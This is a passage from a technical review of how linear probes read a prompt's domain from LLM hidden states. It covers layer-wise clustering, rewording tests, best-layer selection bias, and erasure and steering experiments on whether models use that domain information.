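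Their main result was that the change caused by switching between two different questions grew almost steadily with depth. The squared change was between 0.01% and 1% of the states' squared length in the early layers and between 10% and 100% at the top, so the states there moved by roughly a third of their length or more. The stories also grouped by emotion much more clearly in the top layers when the prompt asked about emotion. By the same logic, a last-token state might separate law from medicine less well after "Is the tone of this question polite?" than after "Which expert should answer this?" A template that changes the task could therefore weaken the domain signal in the deep layers, where Hipolito Garcia and colleagues saw the traces settle.

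### Translation as rephrasing

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps its domain, so it tests whether a domain probe relies on vocabulary, the easiest explanation for its success. A word-count classifier that learned *tenant* and *deposit* from English questions has no weights for the Chinese words, so it can use only numerals and the occasional Latin term. If a probe trained only on English questions could sort Chinese translations into law and medicine, shared vocabulary could not explain the result.

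Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *What the Router Sees Matters*, give some reason to doubt that simple methods would succeed. They took 70,000 prompts from seven datasets in Korean, Chinese, English and a mixture of languages, reduced the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to one vector per prompt, and divided the prompts into eight clusters. When they computed each vector by averaging over tokens, the clusters closely matched the source datasets at every layer. At layer 15 of 32, most clusters contained a single language and mixed several topics. For instance, requests to call a piece of software grouped by language rather than by whether they concerned travel or entertainment. Weighting the tokens by the attention they received gave similar results.

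Their proposed remedy, Funnel pooling, is a stack of attention layers that condenses the states of all tokens into one vector. They trained it to place each question close to its own answer, without changing the language model. Its clusters at layer 15 mixed languages and were purer in topic. This may not mean that the topic was already present in that layer and hidden behind the language, because Funnel pooling is large enough that it could work out much of the topic itself. It has about 612 million trainable parameters, half of which it uses after training, compared with a few thousand per class for a linear probe.

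A linear probe might still succeed even on the averaged states, because clustering reflects the largest differences between states, while a probe can use a small one. It is also unclear how much of the grouping is due to language. The English and Chinese medical questions come from different collections and are not translations of each other, so they also differ in content and exam style. Another language model assigned the topic labels. In a check of 100 prompts, all in English, its labels matched human labels on 82.

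True translations look more promising. The study in the previous section that compared the same questions across languages found the most similar representations in the middle layers, so a probe trained on English at one of those layers would have the best chance of working in Chinese.

### Scoring the label itself

The experiments so far measure vectors, directions or clusters rather than labels. Choo and colleagues came closest to testing labels, using misleadingly worded requests to an AI agent. On those requests, probes beat word counts by 23 points at predicting whether a request needs processing, 18 points at predicting whether carrying it out changes something, and 12 points at predicting whether it needs outside information. But these were new requests, not rewordings of old ones, so they can't show whether a probe would label the same request differently after rewording.

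Two of the datasets above would allow a direct test with little extra work. Wu and Khosla's generator wrote sentences on 20 everyday subjects, such as travel, science and sports. One could train a subject probe on some of the original sentences and test it on paraphrased and scrambled versions of the others. A word-count classifier gives a scrambled sentence the same label as the original because the counts don't change, but it may mislabel a paraphrase. A probe that represents the subject more abstractly should lose less accuracy on paraphrases than the classifier does. If the probe also lost accuracy on scrambled sentences, it would have to be using word order or reacting to text that no longer looks like language.

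Cheng and Kriegeskorte's stories cover eight topics, including health, finance and education, and each emotion has the same number of stories on each topic. A topic probe could be trained on hidden states that follow a question about the story's topic, then tested on states that follow a question about its emotion. This would show whether the topic signal depends on the model being asked about the topic.

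Such a test should compare the probe's answers on each prompt before and after rewording, as well as its overall accuracy. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of the original questions and 95% of the reworded ones. It may have missed the same 5% both times, or a completely different 5%, in which case rewording changed whether it was right on 10% of the questions. Overall accuracy doesn't show which happened. If the probe is used to route questions to different models, the second case means that two people who ask the same thing in different words could be sent to different models.

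## Which layers carry domain information

Two studies reached different conclusions about which layers carry domain information, mostly because they measured different properties and partly because both tests have weaknesses. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute the domain signal to the deeper layers. Their traces for Phi-3-mini settle from layer 16 of 32 onward, and a classifier given the hidden states of layers 1 to X began to help only at X = 26 and did best with all 32. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found that questions on the same subject group together most clearly around layer 4 of 32, and that this grouping fades after the middle of the model.

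### Subject clusters in the early layers

Doimo and colleagues took up to 200 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 9,181 in all, and ran them through six Llama and Mistral models. They gave each model either the question alone or the question preceded by up to five worked examples. At each layer, they recorded the last token's state just after the rescaling step at the start of the layer.

They then grouped the states by density-peak clustering, which looks for places where the states are tightly packed. The density at a state is

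density = k / (N × V)

where N is the number of states and V is the volume of a ball reaching out to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. A state that is denser than everything around it is a peak, and every other state joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. If the density between two peaks hardly dips, so that the dip could be sampling noise, the algorithm merges them. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance, as Aharoni and Goldberg did.

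To compare the clusters with the subjects, they used the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of questions. Let a be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a subject, b the number that share neither, and n the number of all pairs. The plain Rand index is (a + b) / n. The adjusted version subtracts e, the value of a + b to expect from random clusters of the same sizes:

adjusted Rand index = (a + b − e) / (n − e)

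The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. Suppose there are three law and three medical questions, and one medical question lands in the law cluster. Of the 15 pairs of questions, 4 share both a domain and a cluster (a = 4), and 6 differ in both (b = 6), so the plain index is 10 / 15 = 0.67. Random clusters of four and two would match the domains on an average of 7.6 pairs (e = 7.6), so the adjusted index is (10 - 7.6) / (15 - 7.6) = 0.32.

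| Model | Index with no examples | Index with five examples | Layer where it peaks | Clusters over 80% one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | 4 of 32 | 75 of 77 |
| Llama3-70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 7 of 80 | 53 of 69 |
| Mistral-7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | 5 of 32 | 43 of 53 |

The last two columns are for prompts with five examples. The peak for Llama3-8B is at layer 3 in the smoothed curve.

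Near layer 17 of Llama3-8B, the number of clusters drops sharply, from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20, and the clusters no longer match the subjects well. In a version fine-tuned on MMLU questions, four or five large clusters form instead, and over 90% of the questions in each share an answer letter. Clusters match answer letters less closely in models that were only given examples in the prompt. With five examples, the index for answer letters reached 0.35 to 0.40 in Llama3-70B but stayed below 0.05 in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the late layers of these two smaller models, the clusters match neither the subject nor the answer.

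Doimo and colleagues also arranged the early clusters in a tree, first joining those with the highest density between them. In Llama3-8B with five examples, medicine is grouped with biology, and mathematics with physics and chemistry. Jurisprudence is next to philosophy and moral disputes. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues had put chemistry under biomedicine, but this tree suggests that it belongs elsewhere in at least one model. Mathematics and medicine are also on separate branches, although their traces overlapped in three other models. This would be expected if the two fields' hidden states differ in direction but not in length.

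### Five examples from the same subject

The figure of 0.82 probably overstates how well the model recognises a subject. The worked examples came from a part of MMLU with exactly five questions per subject, so every five-example prompt on virology contains the same five virology questions, in varying order. Prompts on the same subject therefore share about five sixths of their text. This shared text could make the hidden states cluster by subject even if the model did not recognise the subject.

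Doimo and colleagues attribute the rise to the model identifying subjects earlier and more accurately when it has relevant context. Both explanations predict the same clusters. One could distinguish between the explanations by putting five medical examples before each law question and checking whether the hidden states group with law or with medicine. Drawing different examples for each prompt from a larger pool would also help.

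The result also held on a second collection of about 6,700 questions, where the index exceeded 0.8 in the early layers when prompts included examples. That collection doesn't remove the problem of shared examples, and its questions for several subjects, such as biology and economics, came from a single source.

The prompts without examples are closer to those of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues, and for these the index is low and has no sharp early peak. In Llama3-8B it stays on a broad plateau until about layer 13. But an index of 0.25 for 57 subjects may hide a good separation of broad domains. Imagine 56 equally common subjects that belong to four fields of 14 each, and a model whose clusters match the four fields perfectly. The chance that a random pair shares a subject is 1/56, and the chance that it shares a cluster is 1/4. Putting these into the formula gives

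(1/56 − 1/224) / ((1/56 + 1/4)/2 − 1/224) = 3/29 = 0.10

A perfect sorting into four domains would score 0.10 on the index when the subjects are used as labels. Without examples in the prompt, some clusters were large and mixed many subjects, but subjects from the same broad field still tended to be close together. The index should be recomputed with the four domains as labels before anyone concludes that questions without examples are poorly sorted.

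### Why the cumulative test cannot locate the signal

The evidence for the deeper layers is weaker. In the test that pointed to layer 26, the classifier for each X received all the layers from 1 to X together. If the domain were readable only at layer 4, a well-trained classifier would fail for X below 4 and succeed equally for every X from 4 to 32, because its input would include layer 4. The results would look the same if every later layer also carried the domain.

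A late rise could still mean that late layers add something, or it could come from how the classifier learns. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained it for three passes over 4,000 prompts, using raw hidden states, which grow in magnitude with depth. The training method, Adam, changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever the size of its input, so a weight on an input of 10 moves the output ten times as far per step as a weight on an input of 1. A classifier given only early layers may therefore not have finished learning after such a short run. Rescaling each layer to the same average magnitude would test this.

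The curve also dips for some tasks between layers 26 and 32. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute the dips to incomplete representations in that range. But an ideal classifier could ignore the extra layers, so adding them would never lower its accuracy. The dips therefore show that the classifier's training affects the curve.

A more serious problem is that the test again scored the accuracy of the selected models' answers, not of the domain labels. Layer 26 counts as the turning point because, from that layer on, the models selected by the classifier answer more accurately than the version assigned to the domain. On GSM8K this can only happen if the classifier mislabels some mathematics questions, so the turning point there can't be the layer where the domain becomes readable. It may be the layer where mislabelling starts to improve the answers.

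Scoring a separate probe for each layer on the domain labels themselves would avoid all these problems. Researchers who prefer to combine layers could also run the test in reverse, using layers X to 32, to see how much domain information remains without the early layers.

### Readable, clustered or visible in the trace

Even with good tests, domain information could appear to peak at different layers. The invented hidden states below have two coordinates, one determined mainly by the domain and the other mainly by the answer the model is about to give.

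| Prompt | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Law, answer A | (1, 0.2) | (1.2, 6) |
| Law, answer B | (1, −0.2) | (1.2, −6) |
| Medicine, answer A | (−1, 0.2) | (−1, 5) |
| Medicine, answer B | (−1, −0.2) | (−1, −5) |

In the early layer, the two law states are 0.4 apart, while law and medical states are at least 2 apart, so the states cluster by domain. All four states have a length of 1.02. Since the trace is nearly proportional to length in real models, it would not differ between the domains. In the late layer, the two law states are 12 apart, but each is only 2.4 from the medical state with the same answer, so the states cluster by answer. The law states are also 20% longer than the medical ones, so the trace differs between the domains. A probe with its cut-off at 0 on the first coordinate identifies the domain correctly every time in both layers.

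Clustering these states would suggest that domain is a property of the early layers, while plotting traces would suggest that it is a property of the late ones. Both descriptions of the model would be correct, but neither method would measure whether the domain can be read from the states.

The real studies differ in much the same way. Doimo and colleagues used states taken after the rescaling step, which removes most differences in vector length, while the traces of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues reflect little except vector length. Each result is therefore little evidence for or against the other.

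*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) examines hidden states for the five main personality traits (such as extraversion), which psychologists also call domains. By silhouette score, the five groups were more distinct in the shallow layers and mixed progressively in the deeper ones, but linear probes could still decode the traits throughout the model.

The closest evidence for MMLU subjects comes from plots in *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), which show distinct subject clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19. The plots reduce hidden states to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point next to its nearest neighbours. The clusters are consistent with subject information surviving into later layers, but they don't show that subject dominates there, because t-SNE can draw small differences as wide gaps.

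### Intrinsic dimension

The change near layer 17 coincides with a change in the overall shape of the states. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways they vary locally, which is usually much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two.

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's hidden states can be estimated from the distances between them. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means multiplying the radius by 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 when d is 2 and 1.07 when d is 10. In Llama3-8B on MMLU, Doimo and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.5 after the first attention block. It peaked at 14 to 16.5 around layer 16, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, then dropped sharply over the next three layers.

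Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, also studied intrinsic dimension, using ordinary text and five models with 32 layers each. In four of the models, a high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models showed no such peak, and shuffling the words of the text nearly eliminated it in trained models, so it seems to depend on learned processing of language.

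Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. Sentence length and the presence of particular words became harder to recover as the peak began, although word presence became easier to recover again afterwards. Probes for grammatical and semantic properties, sentiment, and toxicity reached about their best accuracy during the peak and mostly kept that accuracy in later layers.

These results suggest that a probe can identify the domain in two ways. It can use words such as *tenant*, which are easiest to detect in the first layers, or more abstract properties that become available in the middle layers. A probe that uses both might be about equally accurate at every layer, even though the evidence it relies on changes with depth. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts wouldn't reveal that change, but testing the probe on prompts with misleading vocabulary might.

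The layer where intrinsic dimension peaks is a poor guide to which layers carry domain information. In Llama3-8B, subject clusters were clearest about twelve layers before the peak. Llama2-7B has no visible peak on MMLU, yet its clusters go through the same two phases.

### How much better the middle layers are

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's training task, which here is predicting the next token.

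Later work has found smaller differences for current language models. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models over 24 classification tasks. Probing the hidden state at 60% depth instead of the last layer's changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine models, but the mean gain was only half a point.

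They gained more by reading a different vector at that depth. Each feed-forward block receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, and probes on this copy at 60% depth beat probes on the last hidden state by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The copy mostly lacks differences in vector length, so those differences apparently weren't helping the probes much. It also differs in other ways, including a learned factor for each coordinate, and may simply be easier to fit. If the result holds for domain, anyone building a domain classifier should try the rescaled copy before searching for a better layer.

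The best depth also depends on how one reduces a prompt to a single vector. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs with mean pooling, but in the last third in 66.8% of runs with the special summary token that models like BERT place at the start of a text. A last-token state also has to collect information from the rest of the prompt, so a domain probe on last-token states may peak later than one on averages. This is only an analogy with the summary token, because the study tested decoder-only models on multiple-choice questions and not on classification. On those questions, the best layer beat the last by about 1.6 points.

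Batra and colleagues also tried to pick a layer without using labels. Choosing by intrinsic dimension alone gave results 0.9 points worse than using an encoder's last layer, which is another reason not to treat a peak in dimension as a sign of useful content.

### The best of many layers

Comparing the best layer with the last favours the best one because it was chosen for its high score. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 400 prompts. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points. If the errors were independent between layers, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 93%. In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar states and all the probes are tested on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the excess shrinks to about one point. This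 excess grows with the number of layers, which makes deep models look slightly better than shallow ones.

Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their best-layer gains upper bounds. Their fixed choice of 60% depth is also partly affected, because it is the average of the best depths in the same nine models on the same tasks.

Choosing the best layer on the same data used to score it can inflate the reported accuracy, by an amount that varies between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve evenly spaced layers per model. Reporting the peak raised average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, compared with choosing the layer on some of the data and scoring it on the rest. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on brain recordings, found a larger effect. Choosing the layer on the test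 set inflated the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output but did worse when the layer was chosen on separate data.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible bias, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because its table compares a setting chosen on separate data with one fixed at 8 dimensions, and the 8 was not chosen for having the best test score in that comparison.

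The best layer for a probe can be much less certain than the probe's performance there. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trained probes to detect invented details in citations that a 64-layer model had written. For the name of the journal or conference, the 95% confidence interval for the best layer ran from layer 4 to layer 48, because the curve of performance by layer was nearly flat. The curve for domain accuracy may well be just as flat, in which case plotting the whole curve with error bars would be more informative than naming a best layer.

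### Comparing depth across models

Layer numbers mean little across models of different sizes, so researchers usually convert them to a percentage of the total:

| Finding | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest subject clusters, five examples | Llama3-70B | 7 of 80 | 9% |
| Clearest subject clusters, five examples | Llama3-8B | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Clearest subject clusters, five examples | Mistral-7B | 5 of 32 | 16% |
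| Traces settle | Phi-3-mini | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Subject clusters break up | Llama3-8B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Cumulative classifier begins to help | Phi-3-mini | 26 of 32 | 81% |

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues took the depth where the traces settle as the start of a stable domain representation. In Llama3-8B, however, the subject clusters break up at about that depth, and the states no longer group mainly by subject. The models differ, so the match in depth may be a coincidence.

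Layer depths given as percentages are not fully comparable across papers or models. Papers count layers differently, and the states Doimo and colleagues assign to one layer are closest to those others would assign to the layer before. This shifts the depth by three percentage points in a 32-layer model. Models with the same number of layers can also do similar work at different depths. For example, OPT-6.7B has a late phase of high intrinsic dimension. Measuring a common landmark in each model, such as the layer where sentiment probes level off, would give a better comparison than percentages alone.

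### Early, middle and late layers

The last token's state already reflects the prompt's domain in roughly the first sixth of the model's layers, at least when the prompt contains several examples. Vocabulary is probably enough to explain this. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) found that the first layers are better than the middle ones for identifying which news source a query refers to, and attributes this to the source's name being in the query. Words such as *tenant* indicate the domain almost as directly.

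High probe accuracy in early layers may not hold up when prompts are reworded. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy for some emotional factors peaks early, but that probes trained on those layers do badly on later ones. It suggests that these probes may rely on surface cues such as sentence length. That is possible, but a probe can also fail on another layer because the model encodes the same information in different directions there. Testing the probes on reworded prompts at the same layer would be a more direct check.

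The middle layers are the best default for a probe that has to handle different wordings. By that depth, sentiment and toxicity probes have reached their best performance, and paraphrases have become more similar to the original than scrambled sentences are. The middle layers probably have only a small advantage over other depths on prompts that resemble the training set.

There is no evidence that the late layers lose domain information, and little evidence that it is concentrated there. In these layers, information about the coming answer can dominate the distances between states, which hurts clustering and nearest-neighbour methods more than a trained linear probe. Fine-tuning also changes the late layers most. Doimo and colleagues compared each state's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that the share in common fell from about 0.5 at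 layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17. A domain probe that must work on several fine-tuned versions of one model is therefore safer in the first half of the layers.

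## Whether the model uses the domain information

A probe can detect a prompt's domain in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information to produce its answer. Later layers multiply the hidden state by learned matrices and are much more sensitive to some directions than others. If the domain lies along a direction that has no effect on these layers, a probe will still detect it. For the landlord question, the model could compute its answer from the states at *landlord* and *deposit*, and the legal signal in the question mark's state could be an unused by-product.

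A probe's success or failure at recovering information doesn't establish whether the model uses it. When a model picked the wrong candidate answer in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another run did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

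Two tests can show whether a model uses the domain information, and both change the hidden states while the model runs. Removal deletes the information and measures how much worse the answers get. Steering pushes the hidden states towards another domain and checks whether the answers shift towards that domain too.

### Removing the information

The simplest form of removal takes the probe's direction, a vector w of length 1, and subtracts the state's component along it:

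h′ = h − (h · w) w

The remaining layers then run on h′. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that this deletion removes almost no domain information. A new probe trained on the altered states was about as accurate as the original, for example 98.8% compared with 98.7%. To see why, suppose a state is (y, y), where y is +1 for law and −1 for medicine, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. In that case, the loss in the model's accuracy, whether large or zero, would not show whether the model needs the domain information.

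Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). The method applies iterative nullspace projection inside a model and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. They removed six linguistic properties from BERT's final states, which have 768 coordinates, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, it was right 94% of the time.

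| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

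Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Phrase boundaries are the best evidence for this, because probes found them easily and deleting them did not hurt performance on the task.

The correlation behind the general claim is weaker. The paper reports it as 8.5 (p = 0.871), presumably a percentage, and the table gives a rank correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and lost word accuracy. But six properties are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation, and the losses are hard to compare when one deletion removes 22 directions and another 738. Subtracting the loss that random deletion causes raises the correlation to 0.58, which could still easily be due to chance.

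The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4.

Jiang applied the repeated deletion to two small pretrained models, fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-130M lost 89%, while random deletions of the same size removed under 3%. Deleting a single direction had made the information look almost irrelevant. Linear probes still beat chance after most of the deletions in these models, so deleting the information completely might reduce accuracy even more.

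These models, however, had to use the information because they were trained to output the same label that the probe predicted. A language model isn't trained to output a prompt's domain, so it need not use that information. Even on the bit-string task, one run of a smaller model performed just as well after a deletion that left a new probe at chance.

### Erasing with fewer directions

Deleting hundreds of directions removes much besides the target. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes everything a linear probe could use. When the domain labels are known, it amounts to

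h′ = h − average state of the prompt's own domain + average state of all prompts

All domains then have the same average state, much as the three benchmarks did after the subtraction in the study of reasoning types.

A second version needs labels only to fit the formula and can then erase the domain from unlabelled prompts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a label with two values, this version removes at most one direction, after rescaling the coordinates to make them uncorrelated. By the same reasoning, four domains need at most three directions. In the (y, y) example, deleting the right direction, (1, 1), removes both copies of the label at once.

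Two domains can have the same average hidden state and still be partly distinguishable. Suppose some weighted sum of coordinates gives three law prompts the scores −1, −1 and 2, and three medical prompts the score 0. Both averages are 0, but a random law prompt scores higher than a random medical one only a third of the time, so the AUROC is 0.33 rather than the chance level of 0.5. A nonlinear probe might also recover the domain from differences in spread.

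Erasure can also remove too much. If law questions are longer than medical ones, the difference between the averages includes the effect of length, and a drop in accuracy may come from losing information about length. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses a similar problem, in which the label to erase is tied to the task. It imposes the constraint separately within each level of the task. For domain, one could equalise the averages within each template and range of lengths.

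### Steering towards another domain

Steering adds a multiple of the difference between two domain averages:

h′ = h + α × (average law state − average medical state)

Setting α = 1 moves the average medical state exactly onto the average law state. The control adds a random vector of the same length, because adding any large enough vector will change a model's output.

Answer language is probably the closest property to domain that researchers have tested thoroughly. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish, using the principal component that best separated each pair of languages. Steering Qwen3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18, with α = 5, made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the Chinese share from 89.0%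 to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%.

As a side effect, moderate steering towards Chinese lowered accuracy on 200 school science questions from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because the model failed to give some answers in a valid format. With strong steering, it gave no valid answers.

Domain could behave differently from language, because nearly every word a model writes belongs to a particular language, while "Yes" can answer a medical question as well as a legal one. Results also depend on the steering vector. When Srivastav compared vectors of equal size for steering from English to Chinese, the principal component succeeded in 24.5% of cases and the difference between averages in 11.2%. A weak result from steering with domain averages would therefore not settle whether the model uses domain information.

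*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found an even larger gap between steering methods in attempts to switch which of several values Qwen2.5-3B reported. Adding a vector did no better than chance. Replacing the hidden state's component along one direction worked 96% of the time with a direction trained for the purpose, 59% with the difference between averages, and 56% with a random direction. So a failed steering test does not show that a model ignores the information.

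A successful intervention also shows less than it seems to. The model responds to the direction, but perhaps only when pushed much further along it than any real prompt would push it. Trained directions carry a further risk, because intervening on them can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, as in work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that Jiang cites.

### Tests on legal tasks, topics and professions

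No one appears to have published a removal or steering test, with random controls, for the direction that separates prompts by domain. The nearest experiment on law and medicine works on neurons, the individual numbers that a model computes inside its attention and feed-forward blocks. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, took seven models and seven tasks, three of them legal. They scored each neuron by its value times the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were zero. Then they set the top 0.5% for each task to zero. The results for Qwen3-14B are typical:

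| Task | Unchanged | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US case law (CaseHOLD) | 70.8% | 0.2% | 71.0% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 79.4% | 0.5% | 76.9% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.4% | 0.2% | 84.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 87.5% | 0.8% | 84.1% |

These scores are too low to reflect a loss of knowledge alone. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that guessed at random would be right about half the time. The models had probably stopped giving valid answers. Some baselines are also unreliable. On Swiss law exams, Qwen3-8B scored 14.2% with no neurons turned off and 43.6% with random neurons turned off.

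After Onami and colleagues excluded the neurons that mattered for all seven tasks, switching off the remaining neurons for one task hurt mainly that task. This shows that the neurons are specific to a dataset, which is narrower than a domain. A component for law in general should affect all three legal tasks, but they report only a weak tendency of this kind, in three models. They also chose the neurons for their effect on the answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the models use the signal that a domain probe reads.

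Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that detects true and false statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few out of many thousands of directions, called features. They ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

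Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. On data held out from the ranking, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The shared features were expected to have a large effect, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. But the probe's own features also flipped far more answers than random ones, so the model seems to use part of the information this probe reads. The same could be true of a domain probe, but its weights would not show which part the model uses.

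Random features are a fair control only if they are about as active as the deleted ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) chose random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Deleting nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting the matched controls lowered it to 93.6%.

Other studies steer what a model writes about. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder features into topics and built a steering vector from each topic's features. They report that these vectors control the topic of generated text without loss of quality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, reports that its steering worked poorly for imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. Across all its trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering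 and about 88 with prompting.

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) added vectors for occupations to prompts that already assigned the occupation. In a Qwen model, success on questions outside the occupation's field rose from 25.6% to 34.9%, while the share of answers below the coherence threshold rose from 3.1% to 9.8%. Within the field, success was 80.0% with or without the vector, perhaps because the prompt and question already supplied whatever the vector adds. These experiments show that models can be pushed towards a subject or a profession, but not that a model uses the domain of an ordinary question to answer it.

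### A domain signal that comes from training

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, identified the domain a model had been fine-tuned on, rather than the domain of a prompt. They compared vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with versions fine-tuned on biomedicine, food or satellite images. For each domain, they subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over many inputs. A nearest-centroid classifier matched the average difference to the correct domain in all 12 cases (three domains with four random seeds each).

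In their notation, fine-tuning changes the state for input x like this:

h(fine-tuned, x) = h(original, x) + μ + ν(x)

μ is the same for every input, and ν(x) averages to zero. The classifier uses μ. The difference was about as large when the researchers replaced the image with a blank or random noise, so it carries little information about the input. μ also cancels when the average medical state is subtracted from the average law state within a single model, so it cannot help a probe tell those prompts apart. If the four seeds changed only the sample of inputs, the 12 vectors would be near-copies of just three vectors, and a perfect score would be unsurprising.

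Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the shift affects answers. Biomedical fine-tuning had lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting 0.6 times the shift at eight layers raised accuracy to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. Subtracting the other domains' shift made the model worse.

The random control is less clear. At larger strengths, random vectors averaged about 38%, but one reached 46.7%, higher than the best result with the real shift. However, the real shift recovered between 58% and 77% of the loss on three other benchmarks, so it probably contributes to the damage.

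### What a direct test would measure

A removal test for prompt domain could use MMLU questions on law and medicine, written in one template and matched for length. One would fit the erasure on half of the questions, apply it to the other half, and train a new probe to confirm that the domain is gone. The erasure has to cover every token from the chosen layer onwards, because if it covered only the final token at one layer, attention could restore the domain in the next layer from words like *tenant* or *deposit*.

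Besides random directions, the control should include a made-up domain, such as one that groups half the legal subtasks with half the medical ones, against the rest. If erasing this grouping lowers accuracy as much as erasing the real domain, the model's accuracy depends on information about the subject but not about the domain in particular. The test also needs enough questions to detect a small loss. If the erasure changes whether the answer is right on 5% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, so a loss of one point could be noise.

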